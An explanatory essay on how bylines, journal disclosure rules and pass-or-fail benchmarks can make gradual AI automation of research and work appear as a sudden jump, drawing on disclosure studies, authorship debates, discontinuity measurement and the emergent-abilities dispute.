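# How credit conventions can make gradual AI progress look sudden

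## The claim and its terms

AI systems usually enter a line of work as aids. They take over some of the steps while people do the rest, and in some kinds of work they eventually do the whole job. The public record is often much simpler. A paper's author line or a benchmark's pass mark can show only that a person did the work or that a machine did. On one view of AI progress, the record leaves out the years of shared work, so machines seem to arrive all at once when they first do the job alone, even if nothing sudden has happened.

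Suppose a job has ten steps, all done by people in year 0. Each year after that, AI takes over one more step, until it does the whole job in year 10. If the job's record allows only two entries, "human" and "AI", and the clerk writes "AI" only when no person took part, the record will show no change for nine years and then a complete change in year 10. If the clerk instead recorded how many steps AI did each year, the numbers would rise in a straight line, and by year 4 a reader could extend that line to estimate when AI would do the whole job.

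The argument behind the example runs like this:

1. AI takes over work step by step.
2. Credit conventions enter the middle stages as human work.
3. Forecasters, officials and the public rely on those entries.
4. So full autonomy looks like a discontinuity when it comes.
5. A graded record would have given warning.

If the first three lines are true, the fourth more or less follows. The fifth also requires that the last steps be automated at roughly the same pace as the earlier ones. If the tenth step costs more to automate than the other nine together, employers may stop at nine for decades, and a record of "nine out of ten" would have wrongly suggested that full automation was near.

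### What the words mean

A credit convention is a rule or habit that determines who or what is named as having done a piece of work. For example, most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics in holding that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed this rule in May because an AI-produced result listed only the company OpenAI as its author.

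In partial automation, AI does some steps of a job and people do the rest. In full autonomy, AI does the whole job, from the stated problem to an accepted result, with no essential human step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reproduces a five-level scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted in 2025 from the standard for self-driving cars. The scale runs from systems that can do a single task, through systems that do most tasks but need a person for critical decisions, to systems that do everything without oversight. A record that allows only "human" or "AI" as entries would put most of that scale under "human".

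The word "essential" matters because a person can stay in the process without affecting it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, treats the automation of AI research as complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to run it. Agents can gain one years before the other. A manager who signs everything without reading it keeps the authority, but the signature is not an essential step.

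A graded record states how much of the work, or which steps, the AI did. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already keeps one for its own research and development, which it rates on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of this work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. No measured part of the work was fully autonomous, so a two-entry record would have read "human" in both months. The public could see the change only because Anthropic chose to publish the figures, which Campbell (2026) reported on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

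The ten-step job makes grading look easier than it is because all its steps count equally. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a study of AI-assisted work in information theory, Tian and Narayanan (2026) advise against giving a percentage split between person and machine. The figure would differ depending on whether it was based on hours spent, lines of text, number of proof steps or originality, and a short lemma may have made the theorem possible. They prefer an account of who did what at each stage, from posing the problem to writing up the answer.

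### Which way the record rounds

The argument assumes that people credit work done by humans and AI together to the humans alone. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) provides some evidence for this, citing a finding that writers are less likely to acknowledge help from an AI than the same kind of help from a person.

Records can also overstate AI's contribution. Tian and Narayanan object to the label "AI-proved" as much as to "human-proved", since a largely machine-made argument may depend on one human reduction or correction. A clerk who wrote "AI" whenever a machine had contributed would have recorded a sudden change in year 1 and no further change by year 10. Under a strict ban on AI authors, the record would never change. *AICID* (2026), which proposes identifiers for AI scientists, says that editors and databases cannot tell AI-generated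 papers from human ones. If so, even fully autonomous work is recorded as human, and the surprise has to come from outside the author line, such as from a company's announcement. These problems are not an argument for making machines legally responsible authors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would keep people accountable for the paper and list the machine's contribution separately.

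It is easier to find examples that suggest people rely on such entries than to prove that they do. RAND's June 2025 commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* granted that language models were useful for literature reviews, computer code and tidying drafts, but treated these as day-to-day chores. It looked for a new scientific idea from a model itself and found none. Fifteen months later, OpenAI had a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, produced by around 10,000 coordinated AI agents. The chores were visible partial automation, but the commentary did not count them as an early sign of the later result, though whether it should have is open to question.

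Officials seem to have a different problem. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies disclose how much research they have handed to AI voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics, so governments have hardly any record to misread. Some progress would also be surprising even if credit were assigned perfectly. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that forecasters who extrapolate from the tasks AI already performs will badly underestimate progress on the tasks it cannot yet do. TIME's *Why AI progress is increasingly invisible* argues that the public misses gains on expert work. It describes a test, long since overtaken, in which the median engineer beat AI agents given eight hours, though the best agents still beat well over a third of the experts. "Humans win" was a correct summary of that test but did little to predict later progress.

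### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the work of a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

size = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last data point

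In the worked example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology was at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and is now at 800. The 200-unit gain equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of a hundred years or more large. A discontinuity is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

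In the ten-step job, the count of steps rises by one a year, so the formula gives zero at every point. In the two-entry record, the earlier rate is zero. The formula divides by that rate, so it gives no finite number of years, which on paper makes the break bigger than the one from the atomic bomb.

Missing data would have done less damage than false zeros. If nobody looks at the job between year 1 and year 10, the earlier rate of one step a year predicts the nine steps added by year 10, so the discontinuity is again zero. AI Impacts likewise says that under its method, progress that appears all at once after a long gap in the data does not count as a discontinuity if the trend predicted that much by then. The harm comes from entries like "human" in year 8, which is read as "no AI" when the true figure was eight steps out of ten.

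The method leaves room for judgment. It needs at least two earlier points, and someone has to choose both the metric and the shape of the trend. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive, but no clear advance in cost-effectiveness. The steamship Great Eastern was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The ten-year threshold also fits AI poorly, because the whole history of a task may be shorter than that. If AI went from four steps to ten in a single year, after gaining a steady one step a year, the formula would give five years. That is too small to count even as moderate, though most people in that line of work would call it a shock.

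### Four ways to get a jump

An apparent jump to full autonomy can have four explanations, and plotting the same history on a finer measure helps to tell them apart.

When a jump comes from a coarse record, the AI began to succeed at the steps one at a time, but the recorded results didn't show it. Someone who counts the successful steps in the logs will see gradual progress instead of a jump.

A measure with a threshold can stay at zero even if everybody has credited the machine correctly all along, because it registers only complete success. Where success rates on the separate steps multiply together, the final climb can be very steep. Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026, discusses a measure of this kind, the share of output a sector would lose if all its people left. In farming the share is 100%, as it was in the year 1000, although losing the machines would also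 cut yields by well over 90%. In the ten-step job it is 100% through year 9. Counting steps removes this jump too, so a finer plot alone cannot distinguish a threshold from a coarse record. Correcting the credit while keeping the measure can, because a jump caused by the threshold will remain.

A real jump in capability still appears when progress is plotted on a finer scale, but a graded record would have given no warning of it. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 technology trends it examined. It had picked those trends because they looked likely to have jumps, so the true rate must be lower. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that a large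 jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where the rate is very low, though it treats the question as open.

The remaining possibility is a real jump in effects. AI may take over the steps of a process gradually, but people set the pace of the whole process until the last of them leaves it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the slowest step at Anthropic, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing that wait could speed up the work far more than automating any earlier step did. People disagree about how far the effects of such a jump would spread. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* takes seriously the prospect of AI improving itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone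 will suddenly put everyone out of work.

| Explanation | Steps done by AI, years 7 to 10 | Output of the job | What removes the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse record | 7, 8, 9, 10 | rises gradually | correcting the entries |
| Threshold in the measure | 7, 8, 9, 10 | rises gradually | counting steps instead of finished jobs |
| Real jump in capability | 2, 3, 4, 10 | leaps in year 10 | nothing |
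| Real jump in effects | 7, 8, 9, 10 | leaps in year 10 | nothing, if output is what one plots |

More than one row can be true of the same job. In particular, the record can be coarse even when the jump in effects is real. In that case, people with a better record could have anticipated the date of the jump, but the jump would have been just as large.

### Three dates

*Cyborg Periods*, a post from the ACS research group, divides the history of a field into a human period, a "cyborg" period of mixed teams, and an AI period. Studying a real case requires dates, and three based on this scheme are worth looking for: when AI first became useful as an aid, when people working with AI first did better than either alone, and when people no longer added anything.

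The date when people stop adding anything is hard to pin down, because a person can always match the machine by copying its answer. A comment under the post suggests a test using a $1,000 project budget. People have stopped adding anything once moving a dollar from AI to human labour makes the result worse. This may happen well after full autonomy, since a person could still improve on work that a machine does acceptably alone. The earliest point at which machines could barely manage alone is even harder to spot because, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence, nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that could only just do it.

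The dates need not come in that order, and one of them may never come. *Cyborg Periods* allows for fields that skip the mixed stage and fields that never leave it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests how a field could skip it. In its model, people treat the AI's advice as fresh evidence even when it rests on information they have already used. Where that overlap is severe, the AI alone beats the assisted person as soon as it is better than the unassisted one, so the mixed team is never the best performer. If people were trained to discount the repeated information, the AI would have to be better to beat the assisted person. People who had stopped adding anything might then start again, and the team would do its best work after it had seemed obsolete. In a field that skips the mixed stage, a forecaster who waits for mixed teams to excel before expecting full autonomy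 could get no lead time.

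## Authorship rules and undisclosed AI use

Almost all journals agree that AI cannot be listed as an author. Yet author lists are a natural place to start when dating AI's arrival in a science, because every paper has one and many other records of research copy it.

### The rule and the reason for it

Soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, several scientific papers named it as a co-author. Journals quickly banned this, and on 13 February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) issued the ban that most publishers now follow. COPE (2023) argued that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright licence. Authors who use an AI tool must state in the methods section, or somewhere similar, which tool they used and how, and they remain liable for everything it produced.

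The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets authorship standards for medical journals, also excluded AI in 2023. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must do all of the following:

1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
2. draft the paper or review it critically
3. approve the final version
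4. agree to answer for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy

ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors still should not list or cite an AI as an author, and anyone who uses AI should disclose which tool they used and what they used it for.

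Other fields have the same rule. In *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, all 97 journals whose guidelines mention AI bar it from authorship. The rule also extends to mathematics, since the American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement, according to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

A byline names the people who will answer for a paper, and readers also take it as a list of the people who did the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recognises both purposes when it writes that authorship confers credit and implies responsibility. When only people did research, one list could serve both purposes fairly well. But ICMJE concedes that a byline doesn't tell readers what each person contributed, so it urges journals to publish separate statements of contribution.

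A byline is used to identify both who did the work and who is accountable for it, but when AI is involved these can differ. Suppose a model designs an analysis, runs it and drafts the paper. A professor then reads the draft, asks for two changes and agrees to answer for the result. Journals allow only the professor's name on the byline, which gives readers someone to contact about errors but is a poor guide to who did the analysis.

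Authorship rules ask researchers to disclose AI use outside the byline. COPE asks them to do so in the methods section. ICMJE asks them to report help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data or figures in the methods. If authors reliably did this, bylines would still credit partly automated work to humans alone, but anyone who opened the paper could see that AI had helped.

### How often authors disclose

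He and Bu (2025) checked this in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in the journal PNAS in February 2026. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of a standard journal ranking, and about 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy in January 2025. Nearly all of these allowed AI and required disclosure, and only 27 banned it outright. He and Bu then estimated how much of the text in the papers' abstracts came from AI, using a statistical method that works for large groups of papers but not for single papers. The AI share rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

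To count disclosures, He and Bu obtained the full texts of 164,579 papers. Of the 75,172 that dated from 2023 or later, 76 disclosed the use of AI for writing, or about one in a thousand. Only 0.01% of papers did so at the start of 2023, and the rate had reached 0.43% by the first three months of 2025. Even in that quarter, they estimated, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Policies made little visible difference here either, since two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that have one.

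The 40-to-1 ratio is a rough estimate. It compares an estimated proportion of AI content, which must have been around 17%, with the share of papers that carry a disclosure, so no one has identified the 40 papers individually. Methods for estimating AI content can also misclassify formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers as AI output. He and Bu counted only disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements. Many journals ask for them in a separate section before the references, so the count probably missed some.

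For anyone interested in hidden automation, a more serious limit is that the method detects AI writing but not AI reasoning. The count includes a biologist who designs and runs her own experiment and then has a chatbot fix her English, but not a colleague who gets the whole idea for an experiment from a chatbot and writes it up by hand. He and Bu acknowledge that they cannot separate light polishing from wholesale generation. Their result is good evidence that authors ignore disclosure rules, but it does not show that there are 40 hidden cases of automated research for every disclosed one.

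Evidence from economics suggests that AI use in writing can differ widely from AI use in research. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, searched 24 series of working papers for explicit statements of AI use and ran a detector of AI-like prose on the papers. The detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and about one in eight of the flagged papers disclosed any. Four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify covered coding, data work, analysis or derivation. A study that relied on detecting AI prose would have missed most of the papers that reported that AI had done part of the research.

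Detectors also have trouble with medical articles. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in *JAMA Network Open* by March 2025, while few authors acknowledged any AI use. But the detector flagged only 40% of the articles whose authors did acknowledge it.

AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, counted authors' own disclosures instead of using AI detectors. BMJ Group, a publisher of medical journals, has required authors to disclose and describe their use of AI since April 2024. Of the 25,114 research papers submitted to 49 of its journals between April and November that year, 1,431 (5.7%) disclosed using AI. AlFayyad and colleagues compare this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers reported using it. The comparison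 overstates how much AI use went undisclosed, because the surveys asked about researchers' general use, while a submission need only disclose use for that paper. Still, even the lowest survey figure is about nine times the disclosure rate, which is hard to explain entirely by that difference.

Of the authors who disclosed AI use to BMJ, 87% had used it to improve their writing. Authors reported using it to collect or analyse data in only 44 submissions, about one in 570 of the total, and to write code in 15. These figures don't show whether AI was doing very little medical research in 2024 or whether its share of the work was being recorded as human.

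Some later counts are much higher. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers 1.8 million engineering articles and finds disclosures of AI use concentrated at one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. Authors seem to disclose more when asked directly. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined EMNLP and ICLR, two computer science conferences with disclosure policies, and found much higher rates than any journal study has.

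| Source | Papers | Date | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | full texts from leading journals | early 2025 | 0.43% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | submissions to BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* | engineering articles | 2025 | 3.7% |
| Fourie | economics working papers | July to October 2026 | about 20% |
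| Mohapatra and Pruthi | papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 conference | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 conference | 64% |

So the well-known figure of one in a thousand is out of date, at least in fields close to AI. But frequent disclosure does not guarantee a record of how much AI contributed. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists when authors should disclose AI use. The respondents cared most about disclosing its use for synthetic data, theoretical models and new hypotheses, and least about its use for titles, references and readability. The conference papers showed nearly the opposite pattern, with polishing text and editing code as the most common disclosures. Mohapatra and Pruthi also read the policies of four big computing societies, none of which gives specific guidance on what details to include. Readers may learn that AI was used in 64%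 of the papers and still have little idea which steps it did.

### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman runs a company that helps researchers prepare papers and has trained more than 30,000 of them to use AI. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, he writes that researchers fail to disclose AI use mainly because they fear an editor or reviewer will hold the disclosure against them. He says some do not know what they have to report, do not notice the AI in their word processor, or see disclosure as a burden with no reward. Others know that publishers rarely check. Some think of AI help as a kind of plagiarism and try to hide it, and Staiman's company has seen a surge in requests to remove traces of AI from texts.

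Authors' fear of disclosing AI use seems reasonable. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a bare statement that an author used AI may lead readers to think less of the researcher and expect weaker work before they can see how carefully anyone checked it. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that authors who report important data in awkward English may also worry that a journal might wonder why they did *not* use AI. Many journals require disclosure of AI use for editing but exempt grammar checks, and few authors could say where one ends and the other begins. For this reason, Glynn, a critic whom Bradford quotes in *The Scientist*, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing".

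Much of this evidence is testimony and opinion, and Staiman has a business interest in the subject. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite firmer evidence, a survey of 777 researchers that points to two other reasons for not disclosing AI use: researchers had decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, and using AI had come to seem normal.

As more people use AI, the stigma should fade, which should increase disclosure. But the more routine a use becomes, the less it seems worth mentioning. Staiman met an early-career researcher who reports AI use only for tasks he could not have done himself. He leaves out the tasks he could have done but now gives to AI, which a graded record would need to count.

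### Bylines in mathematics and computer science

Mathematics and theoretical computer science provide a cleaner test because the most important step, finding the proof or the algorithm, is easy to identify. Several teams that published AI results in 2026 were also open about whether a person or an AI took that step.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. Aletheia supplied intermediate propositions for two papers by human mathematicians and collaborated with people on a third, about systems of interacting particles. For a fourth, which calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, it produced all the mathematics without human intervention. People wrote the final versions of the papers from Aletheia's output. The mathematicians listed only people as authors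 on principle, even where the AI's contribution would traditionally have merited co-authorship.

A database of bylines would therefore list all four papers as human work, without showing whether AI helped a little or did all the mathematics. The clerk in the ten-step job would have kept much the same record. In their own report, however, Feng and colleagues grade each result by how much the AI contributed.

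In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two textbook problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Decades of effort had barely improved on the standard methods, and a branch of complexity theory rested on the assumption that much faster algorithms were impossible.

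The byline lists two human researchers, from Columbia and MIT, but the abstract credits Claude with discovering the algorithm. According to the acknowledgements, an Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and the model developed the algorithm instead. The session ran to 16 million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) with no human input. Anthropic then shared the result with the two researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

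Their own contribution was substantial. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced one of the model's steps with results already in the literature, and derived a new version that refutes some further conjectures. They had earlier tried similar approaches without success. They earned credit for explaining and extending the discovery, so the byline isn't false, but a reader who saw only the names would assume they had also made the discovery.

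Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed on 27 October. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, and the paper refutes the assumption that the time required must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The only author listed is "Anthropic". According to the provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

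These two October papers are close to a controlled comparison. The same company's internal models made both discoveries, with similar amounts of output and no human input during the search, but one byline names two academics and the other names a company. The cases differed in who prepared the result for publication, so readers can infer almost nothing from the bylines about how autonomous each discovery was.

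A company is also an odd entry in a record that otherwise consists of people. As a legal entity, it can hold copyright and declare interests, which meets part of COPE's objection to AI authors. But ICMJE expects a group author to identify the members who take responsibility, and Anthropic's listing identifies nobody. Readers also can't tell from the company's name whether its staff or its model did the work, which was already a problem with the OpenAI byline in May.

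### Who reads only the byline

In these cases, the premise that credit conventions record shared work as human work is true of bylines. If anything, it is too weak, because even a discovery with no human input can be credited to humans. But the premise is false of the papers themselves, because anyone who read the 3SUM abstract knew at once that a machine had found the algorithm, and a journalist or forecaster interested in such a result would surely read the abstract.

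Readers who handle papers in bulk are the ones at risk of being misled. MEDLINE, the main index of medical research, lists the names on the byline as authors, as ICMJE notes. Committees use authorship to decide on jobs, promotions and grants. Fourie observes that existing studies of AI in science look at isolated tasks or bylined authors, and so miss the work that research assistants used to do.

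The rules make disclosures harder to study in bulk because they direct researchers to put them in the methods and acknowledgements, which many databases do not include. He and Bu had abstracts for 5.2 million papers, but copyright and technical obstacles limited them to about 3% as many full texts. Anyone charting AI's share of research across a whole field would also have trouble getting full texts.

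Bylines probably do little to hide AI's most famous results. They are much better at hiding ordinary work, such as cleaning data or proving a routine lemma, that would show AI gradually taking over a field's work. It is harder to show that this has misled anyone. A clear example would be a forecaster who expected slow progress because bylines still listed only humans, but the evidence on disclosure does not include one.

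### The case for human-only authorship

The *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* acknowledges that the rule against AI authorship may seem to settle the question "by sheer stipulation". It argues that authors must be morally responsible and that only persons can be, so an AI might one day write as well as any human author and still not qualify. This argument is about who should answer for a paper, and it is compatible with a machine having done all the work.

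Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, give the fullest defence of excluding AI from authorship. They separate causing something from being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child has caused the damage, but we hold the parent responsible. An AI can likewise cause an error in a paper, but in their view it lacks the moral understanding and motivation that would make blame appropriate. It also cannot give meaningful consent to publication. Somebody must still answer questions about the data, correct the paper if it is wrong and face the consequences if parts of it are fabricated. When the error concerns a medical product, patients may depend on that person to correct it.

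Penalties also have to apply to a person, because a ban would have no effect on a model. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (May 2026) reported that arXiv, the largest host of papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, would ban scientists for a year if their work contained invented references or other obvious AI output.

Even when a paper's proofs are machine-checked, someone still has to answer for the paper. Claude verified the main 3SUM and APSP results in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so readers need not take anyone's word that the theorems are true. But as Feng and colleagues point out, formal verification cannot guarantee that a paper properly credits earlier work, so human authors vouch for that.

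Copyright law also requires a human author. A US appeals court upheld the refusal to register an image whose only listed author was an AI system. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, interprets this requirement as a stand-in for capacities such as intention and control. On that reading, a machine with those capacities could in principle qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues are similarly open to future AI systems becoming moral agents.

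Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, attacks the defence at its weakest point, which is that many human co-authors cannot answer for their papers either. A statistician on a large medical trial may barely understand the hypothesis, and in some collaborations nobody can vouch for the whole paper. Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop the accountability requirement, in which case some AIs should already be authors. They could enforce it strictly, which would strip many people of authorship. Or they could ask authors to answer only for their own contributions, which would change current practice least. AI would still fail this last requirement, so one can accept most of Levy's criticism and keep the ban on AI authorship.

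Lifting the ban on AI authors would do little to improve the record. If Claude were third on the 3SUM byline, readers still couldn't tell whether it had found the algorithm or tidied the references. A Stanford conference that He and Bu mention requires authors to list an AI first, so its bylines don't show how much the AI contributed either. A good disclosure statement can report which steps the AI did, whoever is listed first.

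The defence makes it harder to date full autonomy. If an AI does nearly everything, no person may have contributed enough to qualify as an author, which leaves the paper without an eligible one. Resnik and colleagues would solve this by requiring people to do more, ideally from the beginning. Where that has not happened, they suggest that a person could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment. These steps are useful and may well catch mistakes. But people would take some of them because the paper must have a human author, and in the published record they would look the same as steps that the machine could not do.

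## Benchmarks that count only complete success

Benchmark results list the machine by name, so they avoid the trouble with bylines. But many benchmarks count a task only if all of it succeeds. An AI that gets 19 of 20 steps right scores zero, the same as one that cannot start. This threshold effect can make steady progress look like a jump.

### How errors compound

Suppose a job has n steps and an AI gets each step right with probability p, however the other steps went. The chance that it gets the first two right is p × p, and for all n steps:

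chance of complete success = pⁿ

For a job with 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of errors | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors, but the average 20-step job still contains two, and one is enough to fail it. Halving the errors again adds more than twice as much to the score as the first halving did. If the error rate started at 40% per step and halved every year, the score in successive years would be 0%, 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. The score climbs steeply after a flat start, but the climb takes several years, so compounding alone does not produce a sudden jump.

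Real steps are rarely independent or equally hard, so the true score can be much higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose the AI gets 99% of steps right on half the jobs and 61% on the other half. Its average is still 80%, but it completes about 41% of the jobs instead of 1%, because most of its errors are in the same half of the jobs. Now suppose it does 19 steps perfectly but always fails the twentieth. Its average is 95%, for which the formula gives 36%, but the true score is zero. The score will stay at zero until the AI learns that step, and then rise immediately to 100%.

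The formula also fails for an AI that can find and repair its own errors. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and a checker detects nine in ten of its errors and has it retry those steps once. Its chance on each step rises to 0.90 + (0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90), or 98.1%, and its chance of completing the job rises from 12% to 68%, even though it is no better at any step on the first try. Adding a good checker could therefore greatly raise the score in a single release.

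Retrying the whole task also helps, provided that there is a reliable way to recognise a success. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model scored only if it proved or disproved a conjecture in Lean, the proof-checking program, for at most $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. With more attempts and bigger budgets, Astra resolved five, though it succeeded on two of those in only one attempt out of three. But 56 of the remaining conjectures were still unresolved after between two and five attempts each, so retrying seems to help only where the model already had some chance of success.

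The four zeros are weak evidence about the models' abilities, because a model with a true 1% chance on each conjecture would have about an even chance of resolving none of the 68. A correct argument also earns no credit if the model fails to translate it into Lean. Astra disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem", but the disproof did not count because it cost $405 in the main run.

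### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this effect since 2022, mostly in connection with the size of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a typical graph, performance stays at the level of random guessing up to a certain model size and then rises well above it. The horizontal axis shows size, but if each generation of models is much bigger than the last, users will experience the rise as a sudden change over time.

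Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the jumps appeared under measures such as exact match, which accepts only a fully correct answer. The same models improved smoothly with size when measured by the probability they gave to each correct token. If a sum has a five-digit answer, exact match gives no credit for four correct digits, so a model that gets each digit right with probability p scores p⁵. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the effect depends on having few data points. A bend in the curve looks like a break when the graph shows only a handful of model sizes.

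The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two further arguments from Schaeffer and colleagues. Some jumps disappeared with better statistics, as one would expect if the small models' success rates were too low for a short test to detect. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by designing the experiment to create it.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) countered that a smooth metric can improve without the model getting any better at the task. The Brier score, for example, measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and lower scores are better. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75,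 half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

Du and colleagues plotted performance against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of against size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their finding that abilities appear at a tipping point in the loss and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". The 2025 survey lists tasks on which performance still jumps when the metric is changed: modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders), questions about the periodic table, translation between French and English, and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

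Neither a jump on a pass-or-fail test nor a smooth curve on another metric is good evidence of how suddenly the underlying skill improved. Someone who finds a smooth metric after the jump has explained it, but has not warned anyone that it was coming.

More recent evidence from ordinary work favours gradual change. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. They found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks. But the study included only text tasks that a language model could address, so it would tend to miss an AI going from useless to competent at work it previously could not begin.

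### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) has become a standard test of whether AI can do whole pieces of paid work. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video production and data analysis, each with the brief, the input files and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

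An AI agent receives the brief and the files and submits its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The project counts if a majority judge the AI's version at least as good as the professional's. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that count.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, scored 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 that the professionals' work had cost. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that agents performed "near the floor", which was true of complete projects. In about 400 evaluations, they found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some deliverables failed for more than one reason.

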